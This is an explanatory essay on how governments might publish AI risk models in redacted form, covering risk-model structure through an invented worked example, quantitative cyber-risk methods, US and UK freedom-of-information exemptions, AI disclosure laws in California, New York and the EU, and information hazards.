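# Publishing government AI risk models in redacted form

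## What an AI risk model contains and what it is used for

Governments and their advisory bodies build models of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, and use them to support decisions, guide spending and test policies. Publishing a full model may help an attacker, but withholding all of it prevents outsiders from checking or using it.

One option is redaction, in which the owners keep a full version and release a public version with some parts removed, blurred or replaced. Some outside assessors already expect this of AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gives credit for publishing risk models "with potentially dangerous information redacted". The phrase doesn't specify which information is dangerous or how much useful information readers would lose along with it. Settling either question requires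 knowing what a risk model contains.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces risk modelling to the nuclear and aerospace industries, and in particular to the Reactor Safety Study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts split a catastrophic accident into smaller events, gave each event a probability and combined the probabilities into one estimate. This approach is harder to apply to AI, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act still calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods. It does not define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are.

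### The parts of a risk model

A risk model is a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, with estimates of how likely and how large the harm is. A hazard is a source of risk, which for AI is often something a system can do or tends to do. Harm is the damage that follows, whether in money, lives or disruption. A scenario is one specified path through a risk model, from an actor or a fault through a series of steps to a harm.

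The steps and variables of a risk model, together with the links between them, make up its structure. Its parameters are the numbers, such as how many attempts attackers make in a year or the chance that a given step succeeds. The output is whatever comes out when someone runs the parameters through the structure, very often an expected annual loss:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm of one success

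In an invented example of how these parts combine, attackers make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt must get through three unnamed steps, with chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each assuming that the attempt got through the earlier steps. Each success does $500 million of harm. The chance of getting through all three steps is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, so 20 attempts lead to 0.2 successes a year on average, or one every five years. The expected annual loss is 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million.

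That last figure is an average, and no single year costs $100 million. If the attempts are independent, about 82 years in 100 pass without a success (0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly 0.82), and each of the others costs $500 million or more. A few years without a successful attempt are therefore very weak evidence against the risk model. People who want to judge the model will mostly have to examine what it contains.

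A risk model describes what could go wrong with an AI model, which is a trained system such as the one behind a chatbot. Because "model" could mean either, Jackson and colleagues write "risk model" in full where they can.

A capability test measures what an AI system can do, such as how many of a set of hacking exercises it solves, so it gives information only about the hazard. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that analyses built on such tests often miss how attackers behave, whom they target and the precise path to harm. In the invented example, the test score would not measure the number of attempts or the loss in dollars, but a higher score might justify raising the second probability from 0.2 to 0.3, which would raise the expected loss to $150 million.

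A risk model also differs from a safety case. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A risk model follows the order of events rather than the order of an argument. Murray and colleagues suggest that a developer could cite a risk model's estimates as evidence in a safety case.

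### Building one scenario at a time

The method of Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, has six steps. Much the same team then applied it to cyber attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which quantifies the risk in nine scenarios.

The first step is to choose what to model. In the paper's illustration, combining every type of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities. The modellers keep combinations that have been common in the past, drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those in which AI would make a difference. The remaining nine range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by the most capable states.

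The second step is to build the model's structure. For deliberate misuse, the authors split the attempts per year into the number of actors and the attempts each actor makes, because AI may draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones. For the attack path, the cyber study borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. Where an attacker needs every step to succeed, the chances are multiplied, as in the invented example. Where any of several routes will do, the combined chance is one minus the chance that they all fail. Two independent routes with chances of 0.3 and 0.2 therefore give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

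Modellers have to judge how finely to divide an attack into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where an attack is most likely to stall. They also take more expert time, and they require the modeller to write down particular routes, so the overall estimate leaves out any route nobody thought of. An expert who estimates one broad step may allow for such routes without realising it.

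In step three, the authors estimate the baseline, meaning the risk when attackers have no useful AI, from historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement. To test the review process, they altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three changes. The test was limited because it used only one reviewer, whom the authors had warned that some values might be false. However, the reviewer saw both the numbers and the reasons for them, and commented on both.

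Steps four and five bring in AI. The researchers pick capability tests as indicators, then ask experts what a given parameter would be if an AI system could do every task up to a certain level of difficulty and none harder. The cyber study uses two tests, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which draws its tasks from real software flaws. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

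Collecting these estimates is slow. One scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, called for 50 estimates from each of nine experts. A language model playing five different security specialists provided the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

Step six combines the experts' estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each parameter from the range an expert gave, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible annual losses, which shows how unsure the experts are.

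In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss rose when attackers had the best AI systems of October 2025. It fell in the other two, partly, the authors believe, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Comparison with human experts gives another reason to be wary of the simulated answers. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. In places, the human experts predicted an increase in total loss more than ten times as large as the model's.

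Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also note that the model leaves out partial success at each step and any adaptation by defenders. It probably gives too little weight to rare and extreme losses, because the experts estimate a range around the average cost of an attack, not the full range of what one attack might cost.

### Mapping a threat as a network

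AI companies have published thresholds at which a system becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards, but many of these depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to turn such words into probabilities.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which nodes represent variables and arrows show which variables influence which. Each node has a set of possible states whose probabilities add up to 1. A node with no incoming arrows starts with an estimate of these probabilities, called its prior. Every other node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

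To build such a network, the modeller takes a threshold stated in words, breaks it into elements and breaks those into measurable variables. The modeller then draws arrows between the variables, using data or expert opinion, and adds probabilities from capability tests, incident records and structured interviews with experts. The modeller must then validate the network, for example by checking whether it predicts new incidents, and keep it up to date. The paper's example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract information or money. Nodes for the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering lead, through other nodes, to a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email.

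In the invented example, a network could account for differences in attackers' skill. Suppose that half of the 20 attempts come from skilled attackers, whose chances at the second and third steps are 0.3 and 0.15, and half from unskilled ones, with chances of 0.1 and 0.05. The average chances are still 0.2 and 0.1. But skilled attackers have a 0.045 chance of getting through both steps and unskilled ones 0.005, which averages 0.025 instead of 0.02 and raises the expected annual loss to $125 million. An analyst who multiplied the averages would underestimate this loss by a fifth. Murray and colleagues guard against this error in the cyber study by asking experts to assume that the previous step has succeeded. Each expert then has to make the correction in their head, whereas a network with a node for skill makes it explicitly.

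The model can also be used to reason backwards from an outcome to its cause. Before an attack, the probability that the attacker is skilled is 0.5. If the attack succeeds, that probability rises to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.005) = 0.9. Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning, and describe two other kinds of analysis. Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to see which changes the result most. Scenario analysis fixes some nodes at hypothetical states, such as a jump in AI capability, to see how the rest of the model changes.

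The probability tables in a Bayesian network can become very large. A node that depends on five others with four states each needs a table covering 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and there is little data on AI-enabled attacks to fill it. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poorly suited to representing a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

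Murray and colleagues also combine their estimates in a Bayesian network, so the two methods are similar and differ mainly in scope. One models particular attacks in operational detail and produces a figure in dollars per year. The other models the wider conditions, including defences, and produces the probability that a threshold node is in a state such as "Intolerable".

### How much the authors published

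Both groups published their work, but in very different levels of detail. The cyber study summarizes all nine scenarios and gives one baseline model in full, with numbers and reasons. The cyber group promised to release the experts' written reasons, the code and a tool for exploring the results separately. It argues that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

The model they printed in full is a small example of this. To estimate how many groups carry out its type of ransomware attack, the authors start from about 700 criminal affiliates. They assume that a third of these are groups of the right kind, that 40% of those attack firms of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% break in by the route in question. This gives about 10 groups, with a range from 1 to 40. A third of 700 is 233, but the authors write 200, which may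 be a slip or a rounding. It hardly matters, since using 233 would only raise the result from a little over 9 to a little under 11. But a reader who had only the final 10 could not have found this discrepancy or known that the third was an assumption rather than a count.

Jackson and colleagues published a structure, which they call illustrative, without validated numbers, so they had less to disclose. From small trial versions, they concluded that public reports contain enough information, but that extracting and combining it will take a lot of work.

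Neither group is a government, which probably made publication easier. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues regret that much of the data they wanted is not public, because attackers reveal little about failed attempts and victims often don't disclose attacks. A government agency may well hold some of this data, which could make its unredacted model more accurate than anything in the open literature and harder to release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says progress will depend partly on tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different levels of detail.

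### What each use requires

Murray and colleagues expect risk models to help people choose which defences to strengthen, which uncertainties to study first and where to set limits on risk. A government would use these models for decision support, investment and policy testing, which require different information.

In the invented example, Policy A costs $10 million a year and cuts the first chance from 0.5 to 0.25. Policy B costs $5 million a year and cuts the third chance from 0.1 to 0.08.

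| | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected annual loss | Loss avoided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.010 | $100 million | – | – |
| Policy A | 0.005 | $50 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Policy B | 0.008 | $80 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Both | 0.004 | $40 million | $60 million | $15 million |

A ranking is often enough for decision support. An official who wants to know which policy prevents more harm needs to learn only that A beats B, and this result holds despite large errors elsewhere in the model. Whether one success did $50 million of harm or $5 billion, A would still remove half of the expected loss and B a fifth. The cyber study recommends its own results for this kind of relative comparison, such as setting priorities. A ranking is not enough when the decision depends on a fixed limit. If the government tolerates at most $60 million a year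 from this scenario, the official has to know that A by itself brings the expected loss within the limit and B by itself does not.

Investment decisions require losses and costs in money. With the numbers above, A avoids $5 of loss for every dollar spent and B avoids $4. If the harm of one success is instead $50 million, the expected loss without any policy is $10 million. A then costs $10 million and avoids $5 million of loss, while B costs $5 million and avoids $2 million. A still prevents more harm than B, but both cost more than they save. Policy A pays for itself only if the loss without it is above $20 million a year, and Policy B only if it is above $25 million. A finance ministry therefore needs an estimate of the absolute loss, and some idea of its uncertainty, to judge whether the loss exceeds those thresholds.

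Policy testing is the most demanding use of a risk model, because the analyst has to change something in the model and run it again. The separate savings from policies A and B add up to $70 million, but running the model with both policies gives savings of $60 million, because A has already stopped half of the attempts that B would have stopped. Other policies change the model's structure. A new checkpoint, for example, would add a fourth step, which a list of results for the original three steps would not cover.

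Attackers may also change their behaviour. Murray and colleagues concede that their method does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would presumably try when success is more likely. If Policy A discouraged a quarter of the attempts, leaving 15 a year, the expected loss would drop to $37.5 million. If attackers instead made up for their failures by trying twice as often, the expected loss would return to $100 million, so the policy would not have reduced it. An analyst can explore these possibilities only with a working version of the risk model that lets them change the number of attempts, the chance of success and the link between the two.

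## The legal grounds for withholding parts of a risk model

When a government prepares the public version of a risk model, the law forbids it to release some parts and permits it to withhold others. Officials must withhold a weakness that remains classified or a trade secret that a statute requires them to protect, but they may either withhold or publish a draft comparison of two policies. An outsider who objects to a redaction needs to know which rule applies, because persuading the officials will not help if a statute forbids release.

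Most of the legal tests for withholding text come from freedom-of-information laws, which let anyone request government records. The US and UK acts generally don't require an agency to publish a risk model that nobody has requested. A government that publishes one voluntarily can cut any part of it, but anyone who requests the missing text is entitled to it unless one of the legal grounds covers the cut.

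### Classification

In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying information. An authorized official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories. The official must also be able to identify or describe damage to national security that "reasonably could be expected" to result from unauthorized disclosure. The level is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

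Several of the order's categories fit an AI risk model, including vulnerabilities of infrastructure, intelligence sources and methods, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or economic matters relating to national security. Because the order requires government control of the information, an agency could not use it to classify the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, which a private organisation produced. The agency could, however, classify its own version of the same scenarios with better numbers.

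The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide an error, such as a badly overestimated risk, or to prevent embarrassment. They must not classify information if there is "significant doubt" about the need to do so, although the order gives nobody a right to enforce that rule in court. Classification normally lasts 10 years and can last 25, but officials must lift it as soon as the information no longer meets the test for classification, which may happen quickly for an estimate of what AI systems could do in a given year.

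Agencies must also mark which portions of a document are classified and, when those portions are a small part of it, should put them in a separate addendum whenever practicable. A risk model marked this way is already partly prepared for redaction. But officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals an additional association that meets the damage test. Because a risk model is by nature a compilation, an agency could classify one even if every number came from a public source, provided it could describe what the combination reveals.

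### Sensitive but unclassified information

Much of a government's risk model will be sensitive without meeting the test for classification. US agencies mark such material "controlled unclassified information", and British departments mark it "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE". These labels govern how staff store and share a document, but they are not grounds for refusing a freedom of information request, so an agency still needs an exemption to withhold the material.

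The US Supreme Court made it harder to withhold security-sensitive information in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). The Navy had refused to release data and maps showing the predicted effects of explosions at a munitions depot in Washington State because it feared they would help an attacker. It relied on an exemption for internal personnel rules, which lower courts had stretched for decades to cover security-sensitive material. The Court confined the exemption to personnel matters such as hiring and pay. It pointed out that the government could still classify such information, rely on the exemption for law enforcement records, or ask Congress for a new statute. The Navy's maps were a simple kind of risk model, and an agency with an unclassified AI risk model today would face the same choices.

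### The US exemptions

The US Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, of which five matter most here.

Exemption 1 covers classified information. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Exemption 1*, quotes the requirement that records be "in fact properly classified" under an executive order, so marking a record as classified is not enough, at least in principle.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, if that statute either gives officials no discretion over withholding or sets specific criteria for it. For example, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects certain information that operators voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in infrastructure. If a step in a scenario came from a power company's submission, this exemption might apply to that step.

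Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government. Courts in Washington, D.C., define a trade secret narrowly, as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making a product. An AI company's training method might qualify. Its unpublished test results probably would not, but they could still be confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Before that ruling, agencies often had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

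Companies will often have a good claim to this exemption. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for much deeper outside scrutiny of AI developers but accepts that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. The exemption does not cover an agency's own estimates unless they would reveal what the company supplied. Where it does apply, officials can seldom choose to release the information, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to do so without legal authority.

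Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation. The agency must show that a document came before a decision and formed part of the discussion leading to it. Opinions and recommendations qualify more easily than facts. This protection ends after 25 years. A risk model is hard to classify because it mixes facts with judgements. In 2009 a federal trial court let the Environmental Protection Agency withhold a draft groundwater model, reasoning that its changing inputs and calibration reflected staff opinions. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2020), an appeals court ordered the same agency to release the core program of a model that estimates what it costs carmakers to cut emissions. The judges found that the program alone did not reveal the agency's deliberations. Together the cases suggest that an agency can more easily defend withholding provisional parameters than a finished structure.

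Exemption 7 covers records that an agency compiled for law enforcement purposes, but only where release would cause one of six listed harms. Part 7(E) protects investigative techniques and certain guidelines, where disclosure could help people get around the law. Part 7(F) applies where disclosure could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. In 2014 an appeals court accepted 7(F) as a reason to withhold maps of the land that would flood if two dams on the Rio Grande failed. An agency that built an AI risk model to prevent attacks could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker for a model built to compare research budgets, because the records must have been compiled for law enforcement.

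Since 2016 the act has allowed agencies to withhold material that fits an exemption only if they foresee actual harm to the interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The harm requirement matters most for Exemption 5, which agencies could otherwise apply to almost any draft.

### The duty to separate

The US Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record after deleting the exempt parts, so an agency cannot withhold a whole risk model just because one number in it is exempt. The agency must also show how much it deleted and under which exemption, unless doing so would harm an interest the exemption protects. Where technically feasible, it must show this at the place of the deletion.

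Courts make an exception when the exempt and non-exempt parts are inextricably intertwined, and the numbers in a risk model are unusually closely linked because some can be calculated from the others. In the invented example, if the agency withheld only the chance of passing the third step, a reader could recover it from the 20 attempts, the other two chances, the $500 million harm from one success and the $100 million expected annual loss: 100 ÷ (20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 500) = 0.1. The agency would have a fair argument for withholding one more number but a poor one for withholding all of them, because removing either the expected annual loss or the harm from one success would prevent the calculation.

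Exercising the right to the remaining text may also take a long time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026), Adam Marshall, who litigates FOIA requests for journalists, reports a record backlog and 1.7 million new requests in the last fiscal year. Simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days.

### The UK equivalents

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has similar exemptions but divides them into absolute and qualified ones. If an absolute exemption applies, the requester has no right to the information under the act. If a qualified exemption applies, the public body must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. The US exemptions discussed above do not include a general public interest test.

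| Ground | US exemption | UK section | UK public-interest test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 1 | 23: information from or about the security bodies | No |
| | | 24: secrecy needed to safeguard national security | Yes |
| Another law forbids release | 3 | 44 | No |
| Company information | 4 | 41: information given in confidence | No |
| | | 43: trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |
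| Internal deliberation | 5 | 35 and 36: policy-making and the conduct of public affairs | Yes, with a narrow exception for Parliament |
| Crime and safety | 7 | 31 and 38: law enforcement, health and safety | Yes |

Section 23 exempts anything the National Cyber Security Centre contributes to a risk model, however harmless, because the Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Similar information from a department's own analysts would fall under section 24 at most, and the department would have to weigh the public interest.

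Section 41 is less rigid than it appears in the table. It applies only if someone could successfully sue for breach of confidence, and a court may excuse a breach that serves the public interest. Applying it therefore involves some weighing of the public interest, starting from the assumption that the information should stay confidential.

The act gives requesters a right to information rather than to documents, so a British department must also release whatever remains after it removes the exempt parts. Under section 35, once the government has taken a policy decision, it can no longer withhold the statistical information behind that decision on the ground that it relates to policy formulation. This could help people who want to check a risk model.

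### Redaction rules for AI developers

Freedom-of-information laws predate AI risk models. Lawmakers have since written redaction rules specifically for documents about AI risk, although these rules apply to companies.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, the law's term for an AI system trained with very large amounts of computing power, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may redact what is "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.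 A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

The duty to explain applies only to redactions, and the law requires only summaries of risk assessments. On that wording, a company that leaves its probabilities out of the summary has redacted nothing and has nothing to justify. The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the AI carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The invented scenario, with $500 million of damage per success, would fall below the damage threshold. It would also fall outside the cyberattack category if criminals directed the AI themselves.

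Under California's SB 53, large developers assess the risks from their internal use of their own systems and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the California Public Records Act does not apply to them. An analysis for the California Legislature lists removing these assessments from public disclosure as one of the changes to the bill. Legislators justified the secrecy by finding that such material could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But the exemption covers the whole summary, even parts that pose neither risk.

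New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its redaction clause, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), is worded almost identically to California's. An earlier text, recorded in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also let developers redact to protect employees' or customers' privacy, but the legislature replaced it with the Californian wording.

New York also keeps summaries of internal-use risk assessments confidential. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which introduced the new text, exempts reports of these assessments from the state's freedom-of-information law if developers submit them under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, since California puts the matching duty in the same section as its publication rules. A requester could still argue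 that the exemption doesn't cover the reports.

The EU's rules come closest to dealing with risk models directly. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it report their risk assessments to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. According to the copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, these reports must be unredacted except where national security law requires redactions.

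The public gets much less: a summarised version with high-level descriptions of the results, which signatories publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove material to keep their safeguards effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require them to describe or justify what they remove.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code |
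|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
| Public explanation of removals | Required, as far as the grounds allow | Not required |
| Full text | Developer keeps it for five years | AI Office receives it, subject to national security law |

A member of the public therefore learns more about each redaction from the American laws, while a regulator learns more from the European code.

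### Whether governments accept the same duties

None of these rules applies to a government's own risk models. Under New York's act, a developer must be a "person," which the act defines as an individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Officials in both states will publish annual reports on AI safety incidents and must omit anything that would compromise public safety, national security or a developer's trade secrets. Neither law requires them to describe what they omitted.

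No government appears to have accepted California's duties for its own AI risk models. The US Freedom of Information Act comes closest, since it requires agencies to mark each deletion and cite an exemption. But this requirement applies only when someone requests the record, and a citation such as "(b)(5)" gives the legal category without describing what kind of text is missing.

In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing several departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI. A government risk model that used those results would contain classified inputs.

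A government could adopt California's clause with few changes. Its grounds for redaction already include public safety and national security, and the words "to the extent permitted" allow a shorter explanation when a full one would itself be harmful. The main objection is that even a short description of a redaction can reveal that an agency knows about a particular weakness. That is a good reason to occasionally omit the description, but it would not excuse an agency from explaining why it removed, for example, an estimate of economic damage.

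### Sorting the invented example

The grounds for withholding each part depend on where it came from as well as what it contains, so the invented example needs further assumptions. Suppose a US agency built the model to help prevent attacks, using the sources below.

| Part of the risk model | Assumed source | Likely US ground | How clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | Standard method | None | Clear case for release |
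| Harm of one success, $500 million | Published statistics | None | Clear case for release |
| Report behind the 20 attempts a year | Intelligence source | Exemption 1 | Clear case for withholding |
| The figure of 20 itself | Analysts' reading of that report | Exemption 1 | Disputable |
| What the three steps are | Public catalogue of attack methods | Exemption 7 | Disputable |
| An unrepaired flaw used in the third step | Government inspection | Exemption 1 or 7 | Clear case for withholding |
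| Test results behind the second chance | AI company, in confidence | Exemption 4 | Clear case for withholding |
| The chance of 0.2 itself | Agency's estimate | Exemption 4 or 5 | Disputable |
| Comparison of Policies A and B | Draft advice to officials | Exemption 5 | Disputable, especially after the decision |

The figure of 20 attempts could expose the source if only one informant could have counted them, but it probably exposes nobody if several public reports give similar totals. In Britain, if GCHQ had supplied the figure, section 23 would exempt it automatically, whether or not it could expose anyone.

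The public catalogue also does not settle whether to release the steps. Each of the three methods may be well known while their choice and order are not, and the agency could argue that the sequence itself helps an attacker. A critic could reply that any competent attacker would think of it. Whether Exemption 7 applies would then depend on what disclosure could reasonably be expected to add to an attacker's knowledge, which is a factual question rather than a legal one.

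To withhold the 0.2 probability, the agency would have to show that releasing it would reveal the company's results or unfinished internal discussion. If the agency combined the results with expert opinion and other evidence, nobody could work back from 0.2 to a test score, and Exemption 4 would be hard to defend. Exemption 5 would be more plausible while analysts were still revising the estimate than after they had settled on it.

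The policy comparison is easiest to withhold before officials choose a policy. They might then adopt Policy A and publicly rely on the finding that it prevents more harm than Policy B. A US agency that adopts its staff's reasoning as its own generally loses the protection for deliberation. After the decision, a British department could no longer use section 35 to withhold the statistical information behind it, although the department might dispute whether a risk model's estimates count as statistics.

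## When a published scenario helps someone cause harm

Several legal grounds for withholding part of a risk model depend on predicting what would happen if an agency released it. Officials have to judge what an attacker would learn from the text and whether it would help. They also have to consider what everyone else would lose if the text stayed secret.

### Information hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Four of the types he lists apply to a published scenario.

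A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. In the invented example, the unrepaired flaw behind the third step would be a data hazard. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can turn into a working plan without being given the details. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will do it.

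An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm, and a document that singles out a few shortens the search. Risk models are especially likely to do this because they are meant to identify the scenarios that matter most. Attackers probably learned little from the nine scenarios in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, because the researchers favoured common attacks, but they could learn more from a government's list of the attacks it fears most.

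A signalling hazard arises when an action indirectly reveals something hidden about whoever takes it. Bostrom's examples concern scholars' reputations, but an agency's choice of what to publish can also reveal something it meant to hide. If a public version describes ten scenarios in detail and gives only the title of an eleventh, readers may guess that the agency has no defence against the eleventh. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires in this way, citing *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

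Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the danger of publishing a number depends partly on its accuracy. An expert's rough guess at a probability helps an attacker much less than a measured failure rate. Bostrom does not weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so a government can use his categories to explain why an item might be dangerous, but not to decide whether to release it.

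### The argument for withholding

The case for withholding a scenario has four premises:

1. The scenario contains something that attackers lack.
2. Attackers would find it and understand it.
3. It would raise their chance of success.
4. Defenders and the public would lose less from the secrecy than it saves.

Much of a typical risk model gives attackers nothing new, because they could look up the steps in a public catalogue. The sequence of steps may still be new if nobody has tried it, but not if it appears in many incident reports.

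Officials also have to consider what attackers would soon discover without help. Two studies of software flaws give an idea of how long secrets last. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) covered more than 200 privately held exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covered more than 4,300 flaws that researchers had reported to software makers and put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. The samples may explain much of the gap, since people who stockpile exploits prefer flaws that are hard to find. On either estimate, most of these secrets lasted at least a year. But both studies predate AI systems that can search for flaws, which have probably shortened that time.

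Skilled attackers may not need a published scenario, and unskilled ones may not be able to use it. The danger comes from people in between, who have a motive and some skill but lack one piece of the plan. Nobody knows how many such people there are. AI has probably increased their number, because a chatbot can explain a long technical report to someone who could not have understood it alone.

The third premise concerns uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success compared with what the attacker could have learned or done anyway. Information does not help an attacker who is short of money, equipment or practice. In the risk model, an attacker's existing chance of passing a step also limits how much information about that step can help. The three steps in the invented example have chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Perfect information about the first step could at most double an attacker's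 overall chance of success, while perfect information about the third could multiply it by up to ten. Details of a step that attackers usually pass are therefore safer to publish than details of the step where most of them fail. But defenders also have good reason to want details of that step, since it stops most attackers.

As for the last premise, the losses from secrecy are easy to overlook. If a hospital fails to prepare for an attack, nobody traces the failure to an unpublished government report, whereas everyone will know which agency released a scenario that an attacker uses. Officials therefore have an incentive to withhold more than the argument justifies. They can answer that they will brief the important defenders in private. That may work for a few dozen power companies, but the small and medium-sized firms in the cyber study's ransomware scenario are far too numerous to brief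 in secret.

### A rule for release

The four premises lead to a rule that officials can apply to each item in a risk model. They should release the item when:

public benefit > uplift × harm at stake

In the invented example, the harm at stake is $10 billion a year (20 attempts at $500 million each). Suppose publishing a certain detail would raise the chance of passing the third step from 0.1 to 0.11. An attempt's overall chance of success would rise from 0.010 to 0.011, an uplift of 0.001, and the expected annual loss would rise by $10 million. If only one attacker in five would read and understand the detail, the expected loss would rise by $2 million.

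The benefit of publishing the detail depends on what readers would do with it. Policy A costs $10 million a year and avoids $50 million of loss, so it is worth $40 million a year. If publication gave outsiders a 10% chance of persuading the government to adopt the policy, the expected benefit would be $4 million. Given that benefit, the agency should withhold the detail if every attacker would use it but release it if only one in five would.

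This calculation leaves out attackers attracted by the publication itself. If the detail also prompted two more attempts a year, the expected annual loss would rise from $100 million to $121 million, an increase more than twice as large as that from uplift alone. An agency also has to consider items in combination, because pieces that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when put together (the mosaic effect).

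Uplift is hard to estimate because it depends on what attackers already know. AI developers sometimes measure it by giving volunteers a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and comparing those who have an AI system's help with those who don't. An agency could run a similar trial by giving testers either the redacted or the full version of a scenario, although they may differ from real attackers in skill and persistence. The benefit of publishing may be even harder to estimate because it depends on what errors outsiders would find and what new policies they would propose.

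The rule becomes unstable when the harm is very large and the probability very low. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of harm, and publication would add between one in a million and one in ten thousand to its yearly chance of success. The expected cost of publishing is then between $1 million and $100 million a year. If the benefit is $10 million a year, the agency should publish at the low end and withhold at the high end. The agency could not tell which end is right from any record of past attacks, because even the higher probability means only one additional catastrophe every 10,000 years on average.

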